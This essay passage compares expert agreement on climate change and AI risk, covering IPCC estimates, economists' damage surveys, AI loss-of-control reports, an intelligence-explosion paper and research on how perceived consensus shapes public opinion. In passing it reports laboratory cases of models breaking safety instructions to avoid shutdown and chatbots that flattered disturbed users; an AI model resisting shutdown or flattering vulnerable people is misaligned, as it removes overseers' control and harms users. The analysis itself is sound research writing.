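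Experts in both fields agree that some harm has already occurred. The IPCC has high confidence that climate change has caused widespread losses to nature and people. It is virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense over most land areas since the 1950s, but it has low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones.

AI has also done documented harm. The United Nations panel reports that a British charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Criminals also use AI in fraud and cyberattacks. Experts agree that such cases occur but have little systematic data on how common they are. The evidence on jobs is mixed. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish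 data show almost no effect. The panel also discusses deaths linked to chatbots that flattered and encouraged disturbed users, but much of that evidence comes from undecided lawsuits.

Climate damage so far is direct evidence about future damage, because a heatwave at 1.1 °C of warming is a milder version of what scientists expect at 3 °C. Deepfakes and fraud are serious, but they are not a milder version of losing control of AI. Laboratory cases in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down are closer to that, and so is the attack on Hugging Face, but the record of such harm is only a few years long.

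### How large the effect will be

Experts agree less about the size of the effect. Climate scientists express it as climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 an American panel led by Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

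The expected warming is roughly the climate sensitivity multiplied by the number of times carbon dioxide doubles. A rise from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 420 is log₂(420/280), or 0.58, doublings. That would eventually cause about 1.5 °C of warming at the low end of the likely sensitivity range and 2.3 °C at the high end. Experts who disagree about where sensitivity falls in this range still agree that the warming is substantial. The range narrowed because researchers combined several kinds of evidence, including ancient climates, the warming since 1850 and the physics of clouds.

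Estimates of economic damage have not converged in the same way. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 social and natural scientists about the economic impact of several warming scenarios. With 3 °C of warming by 2090, their estimates of the loss ranged from nothing to 21% of world output. In the most severe scenario, 6 °C by the same date, the natural scientists' estimates were about 20 to 30 times those of the mainstream economists.

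Much of the disagreement was about how well societies would adapt, rather than about the atmosphere. Some respondents expected them to do so well that they would hardly notice the change, while others feared they would cope badly. The natural scientists also gave more weight to losses that have no market price, such as the loss of species. One respondent refused to give figures because he did not believe anyone could estimate economic loss from a single global average temperature.

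Neither group was expert on the whole question. Natural scientists know more about how warming affects a forest or an ice sheet, and economists know more about how businesses adjust. A survey of 19 people is too small to show how common each view was, but it does show that answers can depend far more on the respondents' discipline than on which people are chosen within it.

Later researchers have argued about what to do with such a range. In *Climate Change Policy* (1999), Tim Roughgarden and Stephen Schneider kept the extreme damage estimates and noted that studies that include such uncertainty typically justify larger cuts in emissions. Howard and Sylvan (2016) point out that for years the US government calculated the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide from three models by four economists. They proposed using surveys of experts to set the models' most uncertain parameters. The economist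 Robert Pindyck would replace the models with an average of expert opinion.

Reviews have also found problems with the published estimates of economic damage from climate change. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, tried to reproduce a list compiled by Richard Tol, the critic of the 97% study. They found many errors and some estimates they could not reproduce, and ended with 36 usable estimates from 27 studies. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), by the economist Steve Keen and colleagues, raises a more basic problem. Such estimates typically assume that before 2100 the climate will not pass any tipping point, a threshold beyond which a large change becomes self-sustaining. Nordhaus justified this assumption by citing a paper that concluded that several tipping points could be reached this century. In 2022 the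 IPCC decided that the published estimates differed too much in method and result to give a reliable range.

Forecasts of AI's economic effect vary at least as widely. The United Nations panel reports that cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Others expect it to raise world output by 5–7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero in that scenario.

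The panel also describes a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters. Their median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9 to 2 points if AI progressed rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same rate of AI progress. They differed mainly over how the economy would absorb AI, much as Nordhaus's experts had differed over how well people would adapt to warming.

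The size of the future effect also depends on what people choose to do, so the IPCC describes several emissions scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. In 2024 The Guardian asked 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports since 2018 how much warming they expected, and 380 replied. Almost four fifths expected at least 2.5 °C, almost half expected at least 3 °C, and only 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5 °C. Those answers combine climate science with guesses about politics, on which a specialist in clouds or crops has no special authority. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate the risk of catastrophe.

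### Catastrophe

Neither field has an agreed probability for its worst outcomes. In 2021, the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It had low confidence in a rise approaching 2 metres but could not rule it out, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. It did not estimate the probability that climate change would destroy civilisation. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues complained that researchers had barely studied such outcomes.

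The climate consensus therefore does not include a prediction of catastrophe. A journalist who quotes the 97% figure to support a claim that civilisation will collapse is using agreement about the cause of warming as evidence for a much more speculative claim about its consequences.

For AI, the disputed outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree about all three conditions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists for this outcome: AI systems must become capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity to do so.

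AI experts have agreed more readily about present systems than about future ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The Singapore document records agreement about what researchers should study, but notes that experts have no consensus on the likelihood of future loss of control.

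The 2026 edition repeats that current systems cannot cause loss of control, but adds that they are improving in relevant ways. Its evidence ends before the security incidents of summer 2026. The United Nations panel's July report also predates the full accounts of those incidents, but the panel was already more worried than the 2026 edition suggests experts were. It wrote that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept both statements, since they describe weak safeguards.

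### What laboratory scientists and their colleagues could sign

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. It reflects agreement among a smaller group of 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, as well as a philosopher, an economist and staff of policy institutes.

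They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They agree that AI will probably automate much more of AI research over the next few years, that full automation in that time is a serious possibility, and that preliminary evidence suggests full automation could set off an explosion. They also agree that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of AI systems, and that a company or state could escape the usual checks on its power.

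The central question is whether AI progress would speed itself up once AI did all the research. Better systems would amount to a larger research workforce, but improvements also become harder to find. Researchers summarise the balance in a number, *r*, usually defined as how many times AI software doubles in effectiveness each time total research effort to date doubles.

If *r* is 1.5, doubling the total effort makes the software 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8, times as effective, so the automated workforce does 2.8 times as much research a month. The next doubling takes twice as much work but only 2/2.8, or about 71%, of the time, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows.

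An earlier study estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months, and a year's progress at today's speed would then take five weeks. They stress that the data are limited and the model simplified. The historical data also come from research led by people, so they may be a poor guide to research done without people.

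There are several possible obstacles. Experiments need computing power, and if larger models require proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. The paper leaves open whether they do. Training data may run short outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a system can quickly check its own answers. Some research tasks may resist automation, and a long training run takes months regardless of the researchers' skill. The paper presents no direct evidence on this last point.

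They leave the most contested questions open. They give no probability for an intelligence explosion or for extinction, and mention extinction only as the most extreme possible result of losing control of AI. They allow that AI may become superhuman in some subjects long before others, that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, and that AI could also speed up safety research.

The paper is good evidence that concern about automated research extends beyond the companies' critics. It is weaker evidence of consensus in the field, because the authors chose one another. They include no prominent sceptic, such as LeCun or Narayanan, and at least eight of the 22 also wrote, advised on or reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of their strongest evidence of automation also comes from the companies, such as Anthropic's statement that AI completed 26% of its research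 work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

The two documents show that a broader group can represent its field better but agree on less. With Narayanan and Kapoor among its contributors, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could only describe the disagreement about loss of control. Chan's narrower group could call for urgent action, but its agreement is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

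### The remedy

Climate scientists agree that the temperature will keep rising until net carbon dioxide emissions fall to about zero, because each 1,000 billion tonnes emitted adds about 0.45 °C, according to the IPCC's best estimate. Which policies should cut emissions to that level, how quickly and who should pay are questions of economics and politics. The IPCC compares the options but does not choose among them.

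In a survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), a research institute at New York University, economists widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net zero by mid-century would probably justify the costs. Of the 2,169 economists invited, 738 (34%) responded, and those who care most about climate change may have been the most likely to do so. The agreement is still notable because economists' estimates of climate damage differ so much. Economists can agree on the target despite this because those who are unsure how bad the damage will be can still think the risk is worth paying to avoid.

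AI has no counterpart to net zero, because nobody has identified a quantity, such as computing power or the share of research done by machines, that people could keep below a known level to remove the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the advantages of combining several imperfect safeguards but recommends no policy. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of tool for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work.

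Chan and colleagues agree that governments should give priority to finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and restrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. The first priority is the most specific, and could include compulsory reporting to governments and independent auditors. For the second, they only ask governments to consider measures such as limits on how fast capabilities may grow or the means to pause particular research work. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to hold back every company except one it favours.

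The strictest reporting duties would apply to the companies with the most advanced systems, including the employers of some of the paper's authors. That makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. But the paper does not settle whether to slow AI down, and AI Impacts' respondents were evenly split on that question.

### Whether drafting by consensus hides the extremes

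In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the IPCC on the grounds that a text many people must accept may leave out whatever some of them find too alarming. The IPCC had just projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which the models of the time could not simulate. Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued that such figures stick in policymakers' minds, and that with the human cause of climate change established, governments needed to hear more about the extreme possibilities that consensus tends to leave out.

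In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer reviewed earlier predictions and concluded that climate scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They attributed this to scientists' own values rather than to governments or industry. Scientists value restraint, they argued, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one.

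Several IPCC authors, led by Susan Solomon, replied to the first paper in 2008. They pointed out that the report had said what its sea level range omitted and had declined to give an upper limit because published research offered no basis for one. This is a good defence of their honesty, but many readers will remember the range without the caveat.

Consensus estimates can also be too high. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3 °C a decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the world has since warmed by about 0.2 °C a decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than expected. In 2021 the IPCC gave less weight to several new climate models because they simulated faster warming than past temperatures supported. A consensus may leave out an extreme estimate because the evidence is against it.

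The IPCC has also changed its practice, and its 2021 statement about a 2-metre sea-level rise is the kind of warning that Oppenheimer wanted. The criticism still applies where experts can't quantify a danger, because such risks are easy to leave out of a summary.

The AI report does not need line-by-line approval, which should make it easier to include extreme views, and it does mention human extinction. Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, summarised the scientific understanding of general-purpose AI with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), divided expert opinion on loss of control into three groups: some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it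 would be so severe. The 2026 edition is milder and has only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to deserve attention.

The experts who expect loss of control have not changed their minds. Between the two editions, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book predicting catastrophe. The writers may simply have shortened the passage, and one sentence is weak evidence of a general bias. But the 2026 wording omits that some experts consider loss of control likely, while keeping the sceptics' position in full. Publishing the range of individual experts' estimates would avoid this problem.

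The table sets out how far agreement reaches on each of the six claims.

| Claim | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| There is a trend | Near-universal agreement that the planet is warming | Broad agreement that capabilities are rising fast, less on what the tests measure |
| People know its cause | Near-universal agreement that humans caused most or all of the recent warming | No dispute that people drive the progress, but developers often cannot explain how a system behaves |
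| It has already done harm | High confidence in widespread losses, low confidence in trends for some kinds of storm | Agreement on harms such as fraud and deepfakes, little data on how common they are, mixed evidence on jobs |
| Size of the future effect | Warming of 2.5–4 °C likely for each doubling of carbon dioxide, wide disagreement on economic damage | Economic forecasts from under 1% extra productivity in ten years to a tenfold rise in output |
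| Catastrophe | Agreement that some extreme outcomes cannot be ruled out, no agreed probability | Broad agreement that systems assessed up to late 2025 could not cause loss of control, opinions on future systems from implausible to near certain |
| The remedy | Agreement that warming stops only near net zero emissions, dispute over policies and costs | Wide support for more safety research, no agreed condition that would end the danger, an even split on slowing down |

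## How perceived disagreement changes public response to a warning

Few people read surveys of experts. Most judge how far experts agree from news reports, politicians and friends, and on climate change they usually guess too low. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites recent data from six European countries, where people put the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused climate change at between 65% (in the United Kingdom) and 71% (in Ireland). The real share is about 97%.

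Psychologists use the term "perceived consensus" for how much people think experts agree. Many psychologists think it affects whether people believe a warning and want governments to act on it. If they are right, the open split among AI researchers could make a warning about AI less persuasive even to people who don't know the arguments.

### The gateway belief model

The best-known account of this effect is the gateway belief model of the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues. It describes how a message about agreement works in three steps:

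1. A person learns that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change, and raises their own estimate of scientists' agreement.
2. The higher estimate makes the person surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it.
3. The new beliefs, and above all the worry, increase the person's support for action.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because a message about expert agreement changes later attitudes only by first changing people's estimate of that agreement. The model assumes people use two rules of thumb, that experts can be trusted and that a view most people share is probably right. The political strategist Frank Luntz made a similar assumption in 2002 when he advised stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming.

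Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 American adults. Participants answered questions about climate change on scales from 0 to 100. Most then saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, while a control group read unrelated news. Everyone then answered the questions again. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group.

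The team then calculated that each one-point increase in perceived consensus was associated with increases of 0.12 points in belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points in belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points in worry. Stronger belief also increased worry. Each one-point increase in worry was associated with a 0.19-point increase in support for action, more than twice the increase in support associated with either belief.

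Multiplying the effects along these paths gives the model's prediction for one message. A 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus increases belief that climate change is happening by about 1.5 points, belief in a human cause by 1.9 points and worry by 1.3 points. Across all routes, support for action rises by about half a point on the 100-point scale. Van der Linden's team expected a larger effect from a campaign that repeated the message through many trusted people, but the experiment did not test one.

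### Larger tests

Only about one in eleven participants in the 2015 experiment was in the control group, which made small effects hard to detect. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 American adults and put half of them in the control group. To hide the study's purpose, they mixed the climate questions with questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told participants that a computer had picked the 97% statement at random from a large database.

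People who saw the statement raised their estimates of scientific agreement by 16.8 points, compared with 0.6 points in the control group. Their belief, worry and support for action also rose more than the control group's, but these effects were much smaller. Conservatives raised their estimates more than liberals did, partly because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76% for liberals.

Većkalov's team tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The participants were easy to reach online and 68% had a university degree, so they do not represent their countries. They underestimated the consensus by 12 points on average, and the message again corrected much of this error. It slightly raised belief and worry but had no detectable direct effect on support for public action.

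Both studies report their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the message has the higher score about 53% of the time when *d* is 0.1 and 63% of the time when *d* is 0.47. If the message had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

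The published effects from the 2019 American study are not directly comparable with those from the 27-country study. The American study divided its effects by the spread of people's changes in opinion, which is smaller than the spread of the opinions themselves, so its effects look larger. The third column of the table recalculates them using the spread of opinion in the sample.

| Outcome | US, 2019, as published | US, 2019, recalculated | 27 countries, 2024 |
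|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Compared on the same basis, the results of the two studies are almost the same for belief and worry. They still differ on perceived consensus because people in the 27 countries already estimated scientific agreement at about 85% and had less to correct.

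*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues, pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12.

### What the critics dispute

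In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data from the first experiment. He points out that the published before-and-after averages for belief, worry and support combined the people who had seen the message with the control group. When he separated them, the two groups' later answers differed by 1.3 points on belief in climate change and 2.5 points on support for action, gaps that chance could easily have produced. Both the group that saw the message and the control group, which had read about a *Star Wars* series, had become surer that climate change was happening.

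Kahan also criticised the question about the human cause, which began by asking people to assume that climate change was happening. Someone who denied any warming could therefore change their answer on the scale while still denying it.

Van der Linden's team replied that Kahan had compared only people's final answers, and that comparing how much each person changed is a more sensitive test. They also argued that a message can work through a chain of beliefs even when its overall effect is too small to detect. The 2019 experiment supports them on the main point, because every outcome moved in the predicted direction with a balanced control group. But Kahan was right that the 2015 data were weak evidence, and the effect on support that later appeared was less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

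The larger sample does not remove one of his objections. Participants were randomly assigned to see the message or not, so the message did change people's answers. But the study did not randomize how much each person's estimate of the consensus rose, so the later links in the chain are still correlations. People who trust the researchers might raise all their answers after reading the statement, and in the analysis that general willingness to agree would look like a causal chain.

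Research on vaccines gives some reason to doubt that perceived expert agreement increases public support for acting on a warning. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that consensus messages raised perceived agreement among scientists by about ten percentage points, but it found no causal evidence that this perception increases support for vaccination.

John Kerr and Marc Wilson, psychologists in New Zealand, tested whether perceived scientific consensus precedes belief in climate change by questioning 356 students twice, about five months apart. Students who perceived more consensus at the start were not more likely to believe in climate change later. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018) objected in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* that the students' average answers had hardly changed, which left little to explain. They ran a similar analysis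 on a nationally representative American panel of 1,263 people, 905 of whom answered again six months later, and found that perceived consensus did predict later belief.

The American data also showed a link in the reverse direction. People who believed in climate change at the start later gave higher estimates of scientific agreement. This link was somewhat weaker (0.16, against 0.24 for the link the model predicts), but the difference is just within what chance could produce. Some people probably adopt the view they attribute to scientists, while others assume that scientists share their existing view.

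Kahan cites an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message made Americans think humans were more likely to be causing climate change, but the effect had vanished six months later. Experiments on consensus messages may also exaggerate their effect, because most ask participants to guess the level of agreement and then immediately tell them the true figure, which makes their error hard to miss. People who see the 97% figure in a newspaper usually haven't just made a guess. When experimenters left out the opening questions, they found no significant overall effect on climate attitudes.

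Kahan's theory is that people judge evidence by whether it suits their political group, so a consensus message should push the two sides further apart. John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky found such a backfire in 2016 among Americans with strong free-market views, but a later study with a larger American sample did not reproduce it. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. It concluded that the messages may provoke reactance (resistance to being told what to think) among conservatives, but found no evidence that they backfire.

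Researchers now dispute how much the model leaves out rather than whether it works at all. Landrum and Slater list several teams that tried to extend it but did not reproduce its findings, and critics who say it underplays political motives. Kerr later worked with van der Linden, and they note that others have applied the model to genetically modified food, vitamin supplements and Brexit.

The best evidence that hearing about expert agreement can change behaviour comes from outside climate research. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large field study in the Czech Republic, in which people who learned how widely doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines were significantly more likely to get vaccinated. Vaccination is a single decision that people can make alone, whereas support for climate policy depends on many other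 opinions, such as who should pay.

### What small doses of dissent do

News that experts disagree may weaken a warning. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in 2014 that even a small amount of scientific dissent undermines public support for environmental policy. In a 2015 paper, van der Linden relied on this finding to argue that campaigns to create doubt could reduce people's engagement with climate change.

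In an experiment reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a message giving the 97% consensus figure raised perceived consensus by 19.7 points when shown alone, and a message disputing the consensus lowered it by 9.0 points. People who saw both ended up 0.5 points higher than they had started. If the two effects had simply added up, the rise would have been about 10.7 points, so the dissenting message lowered perceived consensus by roughly twice as much when people also saw the true figure. Contrarians can cancel the effect of the 97% figure by making it seem doubtful, without persuading people that scientists reject human-caused warming.

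These results concern what people think scientists believe. People's own beliefs are harder to shift. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, ran the most direct test of telling people that agreement is low. They divided 696 New Zealand psychology students into five groups. They told one group that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, and another, falsely, that only 63% do. A control group saw neither figure, and two other groups saw the same figures about food scientists and the safety of genetically modified food.

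The 63% message reduced the students' estimate of scientific agreement from 79% to 67%, and the 97% message raised it from 79% to 92%. Neither message changed the students' average belief in human-caused climate change. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.44 in the control group and the 63% group, and 5.47 in the 97% group.

On genetically modified food, however, the 97% message did change opinions. Students raised their estimate of scientific agreement from 57% to 87%, and their belief that the food is safe was 4.37 on the same kind of scale, compared with 4.02 in the control group. The message corrected a much larger underestimate there, and the students probably had less settled opinions about modified food than about climate change, which most of them already accepted. The study cannot show which reason mattered more.

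PsyPost's *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* reports that brief exposure to climate misinformation can lower people's estimate of scientific agreement, and that a lower estimate tends to go with less worry and less support for action. Van der Linden told PsyPost that misinformation does not work in the same linear way as a consensus message, because it is harder to predict which beliefs or emotions it will change. The two experiments behind the report had different designs, and in one of them everybody saw a consensus message before any misinformation, which may have weakened the result.

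An honest message about incomplete agreement did no such harm. Some participants in Većkalov's study read, in addition to the 97% figure, that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. This made them no more worried or supportive of action than the 97% figure alone. Većkalov's team suggests that 88% may not be high enough to persuade. But participants had underestimated that figure by only four points, so they learned little from it, which explains the result without assuming that the 12% dissent put them off.

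The experimental evidence that dissent lowers perceived consensus is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lowers support for policy. Most of the dissent shown to participants was also misleading, so the experiments measure the damage from misreporting a consensus. The public might react differently to accurate reports of a real division among experts.

### When equal coverage is fair

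False balance is news coverage that gives two sides equal weight when the experts are not evenly divided. Kerr and Wilson list it as a cause of public misperceptions, along with deliberate misinformation and people's political biases. The psychologist Derek Koehler studied it experimentally in 2016, and van der Linden's 2019 paper cites his work as evidence that false balance can distort how people perceive expert agreement.

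Goldman's rule about agreement, described in the first section, explains why even a careful viewer can misjudge how divided scientists are. Suppose a television programme always invites one scientist who accepts a claim and one who rejects it, provided it can find both. The two guests would appear whether scientists were split 50–50 or 97–3, so their appearance is no evidence about the split. A viewer who assumes that the guests are typical will conclude that scientists are evenly divided. To match a 97–3 split, the programme would need about 32 guests who accept the claim for every one who rejects it, so it would be easier to tell viewers what the split is.

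A programme that invites one guest from each side can represent experts fairly when they really are split. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents were almost evenly divided over whether the chance of AI catastrophe is at least 10%, so one researcher from each half would represent them well. Inviting only one of the two would make the field look more or less worried than it is.

Even with equal numbers on each side, the choice of guests can give an unfair picture. In a debate between Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one guest puts the risk near zero and the other near certainty. Only about one respondent in twenty in the 2023 survey put the risk above 70%. A viewer would learn that opinions differ, but not that most researchers hold neither opinion. Inviting a researcher who puts the risk at 5% or 15%, or showing the distribution of answers, would correct this.

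Whether coverage is falsely balanced depends on the exact claim being debated, so an entire subject cannot be declared settled or open. A climate debate is falsely balanced if it gives equal time to someone who denies that humans are warming the planet, but it can fairly give equal time to two economists with different estimates of the damage. AI experts disagree about whether future systems could escape human control, but they broadly agree that capabilities are rising fast. Giving equal time to a guest who denies that AI is improving would mislead viewers in the same way as giving it to someone who denies human-caused warming.

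### Whether the findings apply to AI

In all the climate experiments, the public initially underestimates how much experts agree on the danger. It is less clear whether the public misjudges expert agreement on AI risk, and if so, in which direction.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge 71 ways AI might affect society, from healthcare and art to warfare. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. The groups had similar views on some uses, including medical diagnosis and crime, but differed on others, such as AI deciding court cases.

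Most of the scenarios were about ordinary uses, so this does not show that the public fears an AI catastrophe more than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 was much more likely than the median member of the public did. The public seems more uneasy than experts about AI in everyday life, but it may expect AI to have less impact of every kind, including serious accidents.

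Both studies asked members of the public for their own opinions, but the gateway model depends on what the public thinks experts believe. Without that measure, nobody can predict whether accurate news about AI researchers would raise or lower concern. Learning that about half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more might worry someone who had assumed that one in ten took the danger seriously, but reassure someone who had assumed that nearly all did.

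AI risk has no simple equivalent of climate change's 97% message, because researchers' answers are probabilities and a campaigner can choose which threshold to report. However, 72% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey wanted more research on AI safety, which a campaign could present as agreement. If the climate results are a guide, such a message would mainly change what the public thinks researchers want, and have little effect on which policies the public supports.

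Perceived disagreement may affect public opinion more on AI risk than on climate change, because people have had decades to form an opinion about climate change but only a few years to think about AI catastrophe. The food experiment and the 2026 survey at a Harvard book event both suggest that opinions change more when they are less settled.

That event began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A moderator then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability of AI catastrophe.

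*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which exaggerates the change because each range is 20 points wide. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

| How much participants knew about AI risk beforehand | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
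|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds the most and also gained the most confidence in their answers. This fits the idea that opinions on a new subject are easier to move, but other explanations are possible. The study had no control group, and Soares was a co-author, so participants who had just listened to him may have felt pressure to agree. The 20% in the bottom row is only two people. The survey did not follow up with participants, so it is unclear whether the changes lasted. In Deryugina and Shurchkov's climate experiment, the effect had disappeared within six months.

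The audience heard one expert's arguments and a moderator's objections, so the event tested persuasion more than the effect of expert disagreement. It does show that a warning can still have an effect when people also hear counterarguments. But in the experiment on climate misinformation, the opposing message removed almost all of the effect. The results may differ because the moderator gave reasons that Soares could answer, while the opposing message on climate contradicted a single number.

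Another recent study varied who delivers the warning. In April 2026, the experiment behind Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, showed 635 Chinese adults a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo, attributed to one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. It then measured how credible they found the post, how much they feared AI, and whether their trust in AI and in science changed. The published data description gives no results. The comparison between scientists and AI companies will be the most useful one, because some critics call the companies' warnings marketing.

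Neither study varied how much the experts appeared to disagree. An experiment that did could borrow most of its design from the climate research. One group would read that AI researchers are divided and see the real distribution of their answers. A second group would read only about the worried half, a third only about the unworried half, and a fourth nothing about researchers. Everyone would then say what they thought researchers believed, how likely they considered a catastrophe, and which policies they supported. Half of each group should skip the questions asked before the reading, and everyone should answer again six months later, since the effects found in the climate research disappeared with these two changes.

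The gateway model makes a clear prediction about people who see experts as divided only if those people treat a warning as either true or false. They would then take the division as a sign that the warning may be false and worry less. But people can also treat a warning as a statement about risk. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge see at least a 10% chance of collapse, someone who learns this has good reason to stay off it, even though the other half see a smaller chance.

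## Whether expert disagreement is a reason to wait

Some opponents of AI regulation think that governments should hold off until the experts agree there is a danger. Their argument has three steps:

1. A costly policy against a danger is justified only when the relevant experts agree that the danger is real.
2. AI experts do not agree that catastrophe is a real danger.
3. Costly policy against AI catastrophe is therefore not yet justified.

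The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each of them has serious problems.

### Acting before the experts agree

Governments signed the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* in 1992, although Gallup's 1991 poll had shown that experts were still divided. Under Article 3.3, governments should not postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is not fully certain. If they had needed a consensus first, they could not have signed the treaty when they did.

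Article 3.3 also requires climate policies to be cost-effective but does not settle how much to spend, so a country can still object that a measure costs too much for what it achieves. A defender of waiting could also point out that full certainty is a higher standard than expert agreement, so a government could accept the article and still insist on a consensus before acting.

The stronger objection to waiting is that people routinely pay to protect themselves against events they do not expect. Most homeowners who insure against fire think their house will never burn down. They are responding to the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of losing 100 units has the same expected loss, 10 units, as a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000.

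The case for waiting also depends on experts being able to agree on whether a danger is "real". That makes sense for a question about the past, such as what caused recent warming. But a possible future catastrophe only has a probability, and no particular probability separates real dangers from unreal ones.

### What AI experts already agree on

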